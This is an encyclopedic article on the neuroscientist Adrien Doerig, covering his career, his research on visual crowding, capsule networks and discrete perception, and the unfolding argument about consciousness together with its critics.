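# Adrien Doerig: career and research on vision, consciousness and neural networks

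## Who is Adrien Doerig, and where has he worked?

Adrien Doerig is a Swiss cognitive neuroscientist who builds computer models of human vision and tests them against measurements of behaviour and brain activity. He also writes about how scientists should study consciousness. He took his doctorate at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, did postdoctoral research in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, and Osnabrück, Germany, and then became a guest professor at Freie Universität Berlin. He is best known for the unfolding argument, an objection to some theories of consciousness that he and three co-authors published in 2019, and for a 2025 study in which he and his colleagues used language models, the technology behind chatbots, to predict people's brain activity as they looked at photographs.

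### Studies and doctorate in Lausanne

Doerig first studied life sciences, then neuroscience and theoretical physics, along with some philosophy. This account comes from a Freie Universität Berlin profile, *Can Large Language Models Read Our Thoughts?* (2026), first published in German in a newspaper supplement in November 2025. The profile does not include the dates of these studies or the names of the universities. His publications also cover physics and philosophy. His staff page, Freie Universität Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Adrien Doerig*, lists a 2021 preprint arguing that the best theories of perception and physics undermine realism, and articles in the philosophy journals *Mind & Language* (2020) and *Synthese* (2023).

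He did his doctoral research in Michael Herzog's psychophysics laboratory at EPFL. It is unclear when he joined, but he and Herzog published a short article on vision in *Current Biology* in 2016, so they were working together at least four years before he finished. Doerig's thesis is *Crowding and the Architecture of the Visual System* (2020).

Psychophysics is the measurement of how perception changes when an experimenter changes a stimulus in a controlled way. Typically, the experimenter shows an observer a small target for a fraction of a second and asks, for example, whether it leans left or right. The experimenter repeats this many times, varying one property of the display, to find the threshold, which is how far the target must lean for the observer to answer correctly at some fixed rate. If the threshold rises when other shapes surround the target, the size of the rise measures how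 much harder those shapes have made the target to identify. This effect is called crowding. Readers can experience it by fixing their eyes on one word of this page and trying to make out the letters of a word a few centimetres away.

Doerig compared measurements of this sort with artificial neural networks, computer models made of many simple units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. The units are usually arranged in layers, and how the layers connect is central to the thesis.

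In a feedforward network, signals pass from input to output without loops. An image enters at the bottom, each layer works on what the layer below has sent up, and an answer comes out at the top. A recurrent network has loops, so that its earlier activity affects its later activity. Units may send signals sideways within their own layer, or back down to a lower one. The activity h of a simple recurrent layer at time t is

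h(t) = f(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1))

where x(t) is the signal arriving from below, W and U are tables of connection strengths, and f is a fixed rule that turns the sum into an activity. The second term is the loop: it feeds the layer's own activity from a moment ago back into the present. Set U to zero and that term disappears. The layer then responds only to its current input, which makes it feedforward.

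Doerig notes that the classic account of vision is feedforward, as are the convolutional networks that transformed computer vision in the 2010s, whereas the brain has many recurrent connections. Researchers broadly agree that these connections matter, but it is much less clear what they compute. In his thesis, Doerig argued from crowding that human vision needs them. The distinction between feedforward and recurrent networks is also central to the unfolding argument, which depends on replacing a recurrent network with a feedforward one that has the same inputs and outputs.

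### Nijmegen and Osnabrück

Between Lausanne and Osnabrück, Doerig's career included a fellowship in Nijmegen. In 2021 he won a Postdoc.Mobility grant, which the Swiss National Science Foundation gives to researchers with a recent doctorate so they can work at an institution abroad. The foundation's list of recipients for the first call of 2021 gives his host as the Donders Center for Cognition at Radboud University and his project as "Generative Symbiotic Networks: a novel deep learning approach for biological and artificial vision". It does not include the start date or length of the stay, and EPFL records that he has left without giving a date. It is also unclear what became of the project under that name, since no publication on his staff page has "symbiotic" in its title.

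By September 2022, Doerig had a second affiliation. *Semantic scene descriptions as an objective of human vision*, a preprint by Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2022), lists him at both the Donders Institute in Nijmegen and the Institute of Cognitive Science in Osnabrück. It lists the same two affiliations for Tim Kietzmann.

Doerig most likely went to Nijmegen to work with Tim Kietzmann and then followed him to Osnabrück. This is an inference from Kietzmann's career. According to *Tim Kietzmann*, a short biography on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, he held a tenured post in the artificial intelligence department of the Donders Institute in Nijmegen before he joined the faculty at Osnabrück, where he is professor of machine learning. The biography gives no year for his move, and the fellowship list names Doerig's institution but no supervisor. The two men were working together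 by 2021, since *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), a paper by Doerig, Kietzmann and others on neural networks as models of the brain, cites a conference contribution of theirs from that year. The paper also acknowledges Swiss National Science Foundation grant 203018 under Doerig's name. This is very likely the fellowship, although the acknowledgement does not mention the scheme.

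The 2022 preprint on scene descriptions also relied on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data, which had no part in his thesis. fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons become more active, nearby vessels deliver extra oxygen-rich blood. The scanner detects this change because oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood behave differently in a magnetic field. Every second or so, it records a value for each of many thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. fMRI is good at showing where activity changes but poor at showing exactly when, because the blood takes several seconds to respond to neural events that last milliseconds.

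Doerig and his colleagues used scans from a public University of Minnesota dataset. According to Freie Universität Berlin, eight people spent many hours in a scanner looking at everyday scenes for three seconds at a time. Doerig told Freie Universität that a person can spoil the measurement by moving their tongue or doing sums in their head, so it works only on people who cooperate.

### Berlin

Freie Universität Berlin's profile and staff page give no starting date for the guest professorship, but his publications narrow it to a period of about three years. His affiliations in September 2022 did not include Berlin. When a journal published the final version of the language-model study, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, in August 2025, the list of affiliations began with the university's Department of Psychology and Education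 and no longer included Nijmegen.

Freie Universität Berlin called Doerig "guest professor for cognitive computational neuroscience" in January 2026. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that gave him a grant in 2026 for work on generative models, calls him a professor of the same subject at the university and at the Bernstein Center for Computational Neuroscience on its page *Adrien Doerig*. His staff page may explain the difference, since it lists him as "Prof. Dr." but gives his position as "Gastprofessor", the German for guest professor. "Guest professor" is the more exact description, and none of these pages mentions a permanent chair.

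His position at the end of 2026 is less certain. The university's last dated statement is from January. The staff page still lists him as a guest professor, but it is undated and seems old, since its newest publications are from 2024 and it lists the language-model study only as a preprint.

Most of his teaching is in the master's programme in cognitive neuroscience. Freie Universität Berlin lists seven courses there:

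- probability and statistical modelling, in a theoretical course and a practical one, the latter with a focus on neural networks and the analysis of brain scans
- an introduction to programming
- applied computational cognitive neuroscience
- three courses in cognitive neuroscience proper, on vision, on consciousness, and on language together with affective and social neuroscience

He also teaches an experimental practical for bachelor's students in psychology. His courses on vision, consciousness and neural networks closely match his research.

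Doerig's group is the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience lab at Freie Universität Berlin. On the lab's page, he describes his main interest as developing artificial neural networks to model neural and behavioural data. He adds that he uses psychophysics, computational modelling and philosophical approaches "to study consciousness scientifically", so he has kept the interests he had in Lausanne. The lab takes interns, bachelor's students and master's students on a rolling basis. Its page lists no other members, so its size is hard to judge.

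Through his Bernstein affiliation, Doerig belongs to a wider community of computational neuroscientists, most of them in Germany. The Bernstein Network's directory, *Find a Scientist*, lists him as a principal investigator, or group leader, at the Berlin site. His listed fields are artificial intelligence and machine learning, behaviour and cognition, and sensory processing and perception. Humans are the only species listed for him, while many of his colleagues work on rodents, fish or insects. The directory does not include the date he joined.

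### Main collaborators

Doerig has written nearly all his work with co-authors, who form two groups with little overlap. The first four people below worked with him on the Lausanne research, and the other three on his later research with neural networks and brain scans.

- **Michael Herzog** heads the EPFL laboratory where Doerig took his doctorate. He is a co-author of 17 of the 20 journal articles on Doerig's staff page, including one from 2023, well after Doerig had left Lausanne.
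- **Aaron Schurger** is a neuroscientist who wrote three papers on theories of consciousness with Doerig and Herzog between 2019 and 2021, the unfolding argument among them.
- **Kathryn Hess** is a mathematician at EPFL and a co-author of the unfolding argument, listed third, after Schurger and before Herzog. EPFL lists her under her full name, Kathryn Hess Bellwald.
- **Alban Bornet** worked on crowding in Herzog's laboratory. He and Doerig share six journal articles, and on two of these they are credited equally as first authors.
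- **Tim Kietzmann** trained in Osnabrück and at Vanderbilt University, then worked in Cambridge with Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, an early advocate of comparing neural networks with brains. He has been Doerig's most frequent co-author since Lausanne.
- **Ian Charest**, at the Université de Montréal, is the last author of the language-model study, a place that in neuroscience usually goes to a senior researcher who led the project.
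- **Kendrick Kay** works at the University of Minnesota's Center for Magnetic Resonance Research. He is a co-author of the same study, which uses the Minnesota scans.

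## What did he find about human vision in Lausanne?

In his doctoral research, Doerig studied how visual items interfere with one another across space and over time. The spatial effects led him to propose that the brain's recurrent connections help to sort visual items into groups. He argued that the effects over time support the idea that perception is discrete, meaning that it comes in steps rather than continuously.

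### Crowding and uncrowding

In the classic account, the visual system builds objects from small parts. Early neurons each respond to edges in a small patch of the image. Neurons at the next stage pool, or combine, signals from many early ones, so they respond to larger shapes over larger patches. Pooling lets a neuron detect a square anywhere in its patch, but it also mixes in lines from other objects. This mixing would make crowding a side effect of recognising objects.

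If so, only items close to the target, which researchers call flankers, should interfere with it. The usual rule is Bouma's law:

size of the window ≈ 0.5 × eccentricity

Eccentricity is the target's distance from the point where the observer is looking. At an eccentricity of 10 degrees, only flankers within about 5 degrees of the target should matter. Bouma's law works well for simple displays. In *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023) measured crowding at several places in the visual field, and a two-parameter version of the law explained 82% of the variation.

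Herzog's laboratory had already found displays where the rule fails, most of which used a vernier as the target. A vernier is a pair of vertical lines, one above the other, with a slight sideways offset. The observer says whether the offset is left or right, and the threshold is the offset at which 75% of answers are correct.

*Beyond Bouma's window* (Doerig, Bornet and colleagues, 2019) uses one such experiment as its main example. The threshold for the vernier alone is below 200 arcseconds, or about an eighteenth of a degree. A square around the vernier raises the threshold sharply, which is ordinary crowding. Adding more squares on either side gradually lowers it again, an effect called uncrowding, although extra squares would be expected to make the task harder still. The full row spans 17 degrees, so squares up to 8.5 degrees away affect the judgement of an offset about 150 times smaller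 than that distance.

The arrangement of the flankers matters as well as their number. In a three-row grid of squares and stars, shifting only the middle row strongly changes performance. Other researchers have found similar effects in hearing and touch.

### Which models show uncrowding?

Doerig and colleagues then compared 12 models, using 40 displays in 11 categories for which the laboratory already had human data. They ran nine of the models and assessed the other three from earlier work. Almost all of them produced crowding, but only one consistently produced uncrowding. The main results were:

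| Model | How it handles the image | Uncrowding |
|---|---|---|
| Texture Tiling Model | Replaces detail in overlapping local patches with summary statistics | None |
| Whole-image texture statistics | Computes similar statistics over the entire display | None |
| Epitomes | Swaps repeated patterns for a typical example | None |
| Hierarchical sparse selection | Keeps the detail but reads it out through few units | None |
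| AlexNet | Passes the image through a feedforward convolutional network | None (squares only) |
| Zhaoping's model | Links edge detectors through recurrent connections | None |
| Wilson–Cowan network | Connects excitatory and inhibitory units in a loop | Squares, and slightly for one set of irregular shapes |
| Fourier model | Breaks the image down into repeating waves | A few displays, depending on the settings |
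| LAMINART variant | Groups items along contours and separates the groups | Six categories |

Most of the failures have the same cause. In a local model, a square eight degrees away cannot make the vernier easier for the model to read. Widening the patches to cover the whole display does not fix this, because the model then mixes each extra square with the vernier. For example, with three quarters of its units removed from the readout, the sparse selection model was right 81% of the time for the vernier alone, 76% with one square and 59% with seven, where guessing would give 50%.

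AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, behaved similarly. The team trained classifiers to read the vernier's direction from the activity in its layers. In most of the convolutional layers, the classifiers were perfect on lone verniers, much worse with one square, and no better with seven squares than with one. Recurrent connections were not enough by themselves either, since Zhaoping's model and the Wilson–Cowan network both have them.

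The successful variant of LAMINART, by Gregory Francis, Mauro Manassi and Herzog, has an explicit grouping step. The network fills in illusory contours between flankers whose edges line up. Selection signals then land at partly random places and spread along the real and illusory contours, moving whatever they reach into a separate population of units. Items interfere with each other only if they are in the same population. A single square is so close to the vernier that a signal often selects both. A row of seven squares is much wider, so a signal can easily select the row without the vernier, which is then free of interference.

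Francis and Herzog also co-wrote the comparison, and they tuned where the selection signals landed to give the least crowding for each display, although they argue that uncrowding does not depend on this. The model failed on stars and two sets of irregular shapes, and two further categories were too large to run. For several of the texture models, the authors judged by eye whether the vernier's direction was visible in the output images.

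Doerig and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem, that nobody has an objective measure of grouping. Without one, a researcher can decide after the fact that the flankers "grouped" whenever crowding was weak, which makes the explanation circular. Others have questioned the role of grouping directly. Moore and Zheng (2024) used displays in which some shapes seemed to continue behind others, and found that these cues had no effect on crowding. Schwetlick, Manassi and colleagues (2025) address this challenge in *Does surface completion fail to support uncrowding?*

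### Capsule networks

LAMINART's designers wired its grouping rules in by hand. Doerig next turned to capsule networks, which learn what to group. A capsule is a set of units that together represent one thing, such as a rectangle, along with properties such as its position and tilt. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published the standard method for connecting capsules, called routing by agreement, in 2017. It works as follows:

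1. Ordinary convolutional layers extract simple features, such as edges.
2. Lower-level capsules combine these into shapes. Suppose that one represents a tilted triangle and another a tilted rectangle.
3. Each lower-level capsule predicts what the higher-level capsules should represent. The triangle capsule predicts an upside-down house and a tilted boat, and the rectangle capsule predicts a tilted house and a tilted boat.
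4. The network compares the predictions. The two for the boat match, so it strengthens the links to the boat capsule. The two for the house conflict, so it weakens those links.
5. The network recalculates the higher-level capsules with the new links and repeats the comparison several times.

Let û(i,j) be lower capsule i's prediction for higher capsule j, and v(j) the current activity of capsule j. Each round adds û(i,j)·v(j) to the score that sets the strength of the link between capsules i and j. This product is large when the prediction and the activity point in the same direction. The process is recurrent because these rounds repeat.

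In *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation* (2020), Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues trained ten capsule networks on images containing either a vernier or a group of one, three or five identical shapes, but never both. They then tested the networks on verniers inside shapes. A single shape made the networks worse at judging the vernier's offset, and five identical shapes restored their performance. Five shapes of alternating kinds usually did not, which matches human results.

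To see why, the team reconstructed the images from the capsules' activity. With one flanker, the networks route the flanker and the vernier to the same capsule, which cannot represent two objects well at once. With five identical flankers, many lower-level capsules support the same higher-level group, so the row gets its own capsule and stops interfering with the vernier. For a few rows of alternating shapes, the networks showed uncrowding where people do not. The reconstructions suggest that the networks failed to distinguish some shapes, such as diamonds and stars, and treated the whole row as one group.

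The team also replaced the capsules with three other designs, keeping the number of units and the training the same. One was feedforward, one had sideways loops and one had loops back to the layer below. None showed uncrowding. This is good evidence that the capsule design matters and that simply adding loops is not enough. It does not rule out that some feedforward network could show uncrowding, and Doerig and colleagues accept that a large enough one can in principle compute any function. They claim that recurrent grouping is more efficient and makes networks generalise more like people do.

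If human grouping is recurrent too, it should take time. To test this, the team showed five observers a vernier between either two lines or two drawings of cuboids for 20 to 640 milliseconds and asked them to judge it. The inner edges of the cuboids were the same two lines, so purely local interference should have been equal. At short durations, both kinds of flanker caused crowding. Performance with the cuboids improved strongly from about 100 milliseconds onwards, while performance with the lines improved significantly less (p = 0.003). Capsule networks showed the same pattern when the team raised the number of routing rounds from one to eight.

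The finding came from only five observers, but a later experiment supports it. In *Dynamics of vision*, Morea, Herzog and colleagues (2025) tested 14 people with lines, rectangles and cubes shown for 20 or 160 milliseconds, and again found that the effect of duration depended on the type of flanker.

The case for capsule networks as a model of the brain is weaker. Doerig and colleagues trained the networks only on groups of identical shapes, and so in effect taught them which shapes belong together. The result therefore shows only that a capsule network produces uncrowding if it has learned suitable grouping. The networks also required too much computation to train on large collections of photographs, from which they might have learned such grouping without help. Doerig and colleagues present capsules as one possible way to implement grouping and leave open how the brain does it.

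Bornet, Doerig and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Shrinking Bouma's window*, that models with a dedicated grouping stage reproduced human crowding in dense displays, while traditional feedforward pooling models did not.

### The dispute with Ruth Rosenholtz

Ruth Rosenholtz, a vision scientist at NVIDIA and MIT and a leading developer of the Texture Tiling Model, co-authored the 2019 comparison in which it failed. That year, in *Challenges to pooling models of crowding*, Rosenholtz, Yu and Keshvari discussed another difficult case, in which large flankers interfere less than small ones. They thought the model could be improved, but also suggested that some flankers might cue the target's location. In 2021 Bornet, Doerig and others concluded that such cueing could not explain the global effects in crowding.

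The disagreement resurfaced when Rosenholtz argued, in *Visual Attention in Crisis*, that many effects which psychologists attribute to attention come from the loss of detail in peripheral vision, away from the point of gaze. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published her article with some 30 commentaries, including "Starting a revolution with a refuted model?" (2025) by Bornet, Herzog and Doerig. They objected that the Texture Tiling Model fails in many experiments because it is local, feedforward and low-level, with a single stage. They also argued that replacing attention with peripheral vision is unwarranted because neither is settled.

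Rosenholtz replied that vernier judgements are a special case of unusually fine vision, and questioned whether the critics had run the definitive test, but did not go into detail. She also said that she had never meant the model to cover vision in general, and that it could be useful even if it was wrong in places. She added that her case about attention rests mainly on visual search, scene perception and doing two tasks at once, where her experiments on peripheral vision support it.

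The critics have the stronger case on crowding, since the reply does not explain how the model could produce uncrowding. But the failure weakens Rosenholtz's wider argument much less, because most of her evidence comes from other tasks.

### Does perception come in steps?

Doerig studied interference over time with Leila Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog, using a display called sequential metacontrast. It starts with a vertical line in the centre. Pairs of lines then appear further and further out, each for 20 milliseconds, with gaps of about the same length. Observers see two streams of lines spreading from the centre, but not the central line, because the later lines mask it. If the central line has a vernier offset, however, the later lines seem to have that offset too, even though they are straight.

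In *Feature integration within discrete time windows* (2019), Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog added a second offset, in the opposite direction, to a later line. If the visual system blends the two offsets, they cancel out and observers can only guess. The researchers first adjusted each offset so that observers answered correctly about 75% of the time when it appeared alone.

In the first experiment, ten observers saw the second offset 290, 450 or 570 milliseconds after the start. The offsets cancelled out at 290 and 450 milliseconds, but at 570 observers reported the later one. The researchers then explained the display and asked the observers to report only the central offset. Nobody could report it separately at 290 milliseconds, and only about half could at 450. Blending is therefore involuntary for at least 290 milliseconds, and for up to 450 in some people.

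The next experiment, the most important for the claim about discrete steps, had three offsets: one at the start, an opposite one at 330 milliseconds and a third at 490. The first two cancelled out, but observers could still report the third. The second and third were closer together than the first two in both time (160 milliseconds apart rather than 330) and space, so closeness alone cannot explain which offsets blend. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues inferred that the first two offsets fell into one time window and the third into the next.

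In another experiment, with a straight central line, observers could report opposite offsets at 330 and 490 milliseconds separately, so the window seems to open when the display starts, not at the first offset. In a further experiment with a longer display, three offsets before 450 milliseconds blended together, as did three after it, but the two sets did not blend with each other.

The authors explain this with a two-stage model. In the first stage, the brain processes features unconsciously and in fine detail. A "memory box" for each location collects evidence E according to

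dE/dt = −E/τ + stim

where stim is +1 for an offset in one direction, −1 for the opposite direction and 0 for a straight line, and τ sets how quickly old evidence fades. When an item disappears, its box stores the result. At the end of the window, which the authors usually set at 425 milliseconds, the model adds up the boxes for the attended stream and passes the sum to a decision stage. Only then does a conscious percept occur, with all its features at once. The model fitted all four experiments, though the authors chose its settings by hand from the first.

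The main objection is that a continuous account could explain such effects equally well. Tomer Fekete and colleagues raised this objection in 2018 to an earlier version of the two-stage model, which Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski had presented in *Time Slices* (2016). Fekete's group proposed that the brain combines recent information in a window that slides smoothly through time. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog replied in *Building perception block by block* (2019) that simple sliding windows cannot explain apparent motion, in which two flashes at different places look like one moving object. The brain cannot determine the direction of motion until the second flash, yet people see the movement as happening before it.

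That reply appeared nine months before the metacontrast experiments, which make a stronger case. A simple sliding window should blend offsets 160 milliseconds apart more readily than offsets 330 milliseconds apart, but observers blended the offsets 330 milliseconds apart more readily. The evidence for discrete consciousness is still indirect, because observers answered after the display had ended. Their answers show which offsets they could tell apart, not when they became aware of them. The psychologist Peter White, quoted in *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism*, doubts that it is clear what kind of evidence would demonstrate discrete frames.

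Herzog's laboratory has continued this work without Doerig, who later cited such long-lasting effects as evidence against local theories of consciousness. In *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted* (2024), Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog flashed other objects, such as a ring, during the stream. The offsets still blended, so a window seems to stay open once it has started. In 2023, the same researchers reported that the window's length depends on how much the visual system has to process, which counts against a fixed internal clock.

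## What has he argued about consciousness, and how have critics replied?

Like most research on consciousness, the sequential metacontrast experiments depend on what observers report. In 2019 Doerig began to publish on what researchers can learn from such evidence. With Schurger, Hess and Herzog, he argued that no experiment could support one prominent family of theories. Most of the replies concern what counts as evidence about consciousness, and the two sides still disagree about that.

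### The unfolding argument

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) argues against causal structure theories, which identify consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another, regardless of what the system does. It discusses two such theories. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that the first feedforward sweep of activity through the visual system is unconscious, and that consciousness begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) starts from features that every experience supposedly has, such as unity, and derives from them a quantity called Φ, which measures how conscious a system is. Φ is zero for purely feedforward systems and, as Doerig and colleagues read the theory, above zero for all recurrent ones.

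Both theories seem to have evidence behind them. Recurrent activity in the visual cortex disappears when masking or anaesthesia stops people from seeing a figure. A practical stand-in for Φ is low in coma and high in wakefulness. Doerig and his co-authors argue from four premises that such findings cannot support either theory:

1. Scientists rely on physical measurements, which in this field rest on people's reports of what they experience.
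2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

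A very small circuit illustrates premise 2. Suppose that it must determine whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s, a property called parity. A single XOR gate can do this. The gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. One input is the new bit, x(t), and the other is the gate's own previous output, s(t−1), which starts at 0:

s(t) = x(t) XOR s(t−1)

For the bits 1, 0, 1, the output goes 1, 1, 0, and the final 0 means that the number of 1s is even. To unfold the circuit, an engineer removes the loop and puts three gates in a row:

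a = x(1) XOR 0

b = x(2) XOR a

c = x(3) XOR b

For the same bits, a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. Each gate computes the same thing as one pass round the loop, so the two circuits give the same output for all eight possible inputs. The circuit without the loop needs more hardware, because a fourth bit would require a fourth gate, whereas the loop could handle it with another pass.

The general claim, from the theory of computation, is that both recurrent and feedforward networks can approximate any input-output function as closely as desired, although the feedforward version often needs many more neurons. An experiment on consciousness is one such function, with pictures as inputs and button presses or spoken reports as outputs. The authors argue that stimulating the brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses doesn't change this, because the stimulation is just another input.

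This leaves defenders of a causal structure theory with a dilemma. If they accept that the unfolded network is conscious, the theory is false, because the network lacks the structure the theory requires. If they insist that the network is unconscious, the theory is outside science, because the network gives exactly the same reports as the conscious original. Their only reason to treat the two differently would then be the theory itself, which is circular reasoning.

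In one example, Doerig and his co-authors describe a surgeon who replaces a patient's sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same nerve signals as the original tissue, so the patient still says that the rain sounds like music. A causal structure theorist must either accept that the patient hears consciously or claim that there is a difference no test could detect.

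Conversely, Doerig and his co-authors raise a feedforward network's Φ without changing its behaviour by inserting a recurrent device with high Φ and then a feedforward stage that reverses the device's effect. The same method, they argue, could produce a network that reports seeing a cat while IIT implies that it is smelling ham.

Doerig and colleagues accept that loops matter in real brains, which have to fit inside a skull and run on limited energy, because recurrent wiring is usually more efficient. Φ could therefore be a useful marker of consciousness in humans without being the same thing as consciousness. They conclude that researchers should explain consciousness by what it does. Functionalist theories such as global workspace theory do this, so they exempt them from their argument. On global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and a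 feedforward network can broadcast too.

In an article in *Mind & Language*, Doerig and the philosopher Matthias Michel also used experimental evidence to argue against local theories of consciousness, according to which people are conscious of a feature once sensory areas represent it well enough. Their evidence included long-lasting unconscious effects like those in sequential metacontrast.

### Can a feedforward copy really match a brain?

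Few critics have concentrated on premise 2. The point does not depend on size, even if unfolding a whole brain would take an impossibly large network. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, designed two circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after receiving eight quarters. Both have three bits of memory and pass through eight matching internal states. One has feedback between its components and a Φ above zero, while the other sends information only one way between components and has a Φ of zero. Hanson and Walker conclude that IIT is already false if experimenters infer consciousness from behaviour, and unfalsifiable if they infer it from the way the circuit encodes its states.

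*Time consciousness*, an article on how theories of consciousness treat time, objects that the argument assumes a system receives its input at one discrete moment and gives its output at another. The article connects this assumption with Doerig and his co-authors' view that perception is discrete. That connection may explain why the argument appeals to them, but it does not refute the argument. If continuous timing affected what people report, it would be part of the input-output function that the copy has to match.

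Herzog, Schurger and Doerig later offered a version that avoids unfolding by replacing the feedforward network with a robot controlled by a computer simulation of a brain. In *When philosophical nuance matters*, Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) reject premise 2 but find this version somewhat less controversial. They compare it with a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the population of China simulates a brain by telephone. Block wanted to show that performing the right functions might not be enough for consciousness. Doerig and his co-authors use a similar case to support the opposite conclusion, so intuitions about such cases are weak evidence for either side.

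### May brain measurements count as evidence?

Johannes Kleiner, of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, rejected premise 4. He argued that brain measurements can help test a theory, and that the argument fails without the premise. The argument needs it because measuring the insides of the two systems would easily tell them apart.

Following Kleiner, Usher and colleagues propose a test. A researcher briefly disrupts recurrent processing in one brain area with magnetic pulses, and volunteers say whether their experience changes. The researcher can interpret the result without assuming that recurrence is necessary for consciousness, so the test is not circular.

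They are right that brain data can raise or lower confidence in a theory without circularity. But this experiment still depends on reports, and a feedforward copy would by definition give the same reports in response to the pulses. The result could show that human brains need recurrent processing for normal experience, but it could not show directly that the copy lacks experience.

Usher and colleagues base that further conclusion on similarity. Humans are the only beings known for certain to be conscious, and a recurrent robot resembles them in its causal structure. The cerebellum, whose wiring is largely feedforward, seems to contribute nothing to human consciousness. They argue that it is therefore reasonable to be less confident that the feedforward robot is conscious. This is ordinary scientific reasoning, and it weakens the claim that defenders of recurrence have no grounds beyond the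 theory itself. But the grounds are indirect, and they get weaker the less a system resembles a human.

### Is first-person experience the starting point?

Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues objected to premise 1. In their view, a science of consciousness starts from experience itself, which each person knows directly, and reports are only a means of finding out about it in others. The 2023 critique, which Tsuchiya co-wrote, gives the example of an alert person attending to a clear, unmasked picture. An experimenter can conclude without asking that the person sees it consciously, because the experimenter would see it in the same situation.

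Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, agree that this is the central question. They reply that science depends on measurement, and that scientists can measure pure experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. They also argue that nobody can simply declare experience to be the ground truth, because scientists have to back up theories with data. They add that even when participants give no report, experimenters use some other public sign, such as an involuntary eye movement.

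Herzog and colleagues then argue that the appeal to experience counts against IIT. The unfolding argument implies that, if IIT is true, a system's experience can vary freely while everything it says and does stays the same. Experience would then not affect reports, so reports would be no guide to it. But IIT's axioms rest on what people say about their own experience. They conclude that anyone who accepts IIT has to reject its axioms.

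This is their most forceful reply, but a defender of IIT could answer that reports are reliable in healthy humans even if they would not be in an artificial copy. Larissa Albantakis, who helped to develop IIT, takes roughly this position in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025). She writes that researchers can validate theories only through their own experience, in healthy adults who can report it, and must then extrapolate to other systems. That preserves a role for experiments, but it does not provide a way to choose between theories that agree about healthy adults and disagree about everything else.

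### Does the problem reach most theories?

Some critics think that the argument proves too much. Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, describe a test of a theory as a comparison between two parts of a dataset o. From internal data, such as a brain scan, the theory yields a set of possible experiences, pred(o). From reports or behaviour, the experimenter infers an experience, inf(o). The theory fails the test if

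inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

that is, if the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones.

Kleiner and Hoel consider replacing the system with another that gives the same reports but has different internal data, chosen so that the theory's predictions for the two systems have nothing in common. The experience inferred from the reports stays the same, so it cannot fit both predictions, and at least one of the systems contradicts the theory. If internal data can always vary while reports stay fixed, such a pair exists for every possible report, and they prove that either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong. Unfolding is one way to make the replacement.

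Tying predictions to reports does not help, because Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the reports fully determine the internal data a theory uses, the theory is either already false or impossible to falsify. They think this arguably applies to global workspace theory, which Doerig and his co-authors had exempted. Other sciences avoid the problem because they have two independent measurements. A physicist can predict a gas's temperature from the motion of its molecules and then check it with a thermometer, but no comparable instrument exists for measuring experience.

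Usher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing behaviour from the algorithm that produces it. Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It behaves like a person but uses a completely different algorithm. If identical behaviour makes differences in wiring untestable, it should also make differences in algorithm untestable. Functionalist theories are about algorithms, so they would be untestable too.

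Herzog and colleagues accept that the problem affects the many theories that identify consciousness with a particular non-functional process. They deny that it affects a workspace defined by its function, and say that a lookup table (a list of stored answers) with the right behaviour would also count as such a workspace. This is hard to accept. If a lookup table counts as a global workspace, the theory no longer explains much about how information moves through a mind, and is hard to distinguish from behaviourism, the view that mental states are dispositions to behave. If it doesn't count, the theory faces the same dilemma as IIT. The unfolding argument therefore seems to reveal a difficulty in testing theories of consciousness in general, not just causal structure theories.

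### The hard criteria

By 2020 Doerig was also demanding more of functionalist theories. In *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) proposed a checklist of criteria and applied it to 13 theories. They sorted the theories into four classes by the criterion each has the most trouble meeting.

| Criterion | What a theory's defenders must do | Theories challenged |
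|---|---|---|
| Paradigm cases | Explain cases that have both a conscious and an unconscious version | Neural Darwinism, orchestrated objective reduction |
| Unfolding argument | Show how experiments could support or refute the theory | IIT, recurrent processing |
| Small and large networks | Decide whether tiny networks are conscious, and which parts of a large one are | Global workspace, higher-order thought, predictive processing, adaptive resonance |
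| Other systems | Predict which systems besides awake humans are conscious | Thalamocortical loops, NMDA, attention schema, sensorimotor, self comes to mind |

Masking is a paradigm case. An arrow flashed just before another shape may be visible or invisible, depending on the interval between them, and even an invisible arrow can speed up or slow down a response. The rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own, does not qualify, because they are conscious throughout and only the content of their experience changes. Neural Darwinism fails in a similar way because it links consciousness to the binding of features into a single percept, and binding also happens unconsciously.

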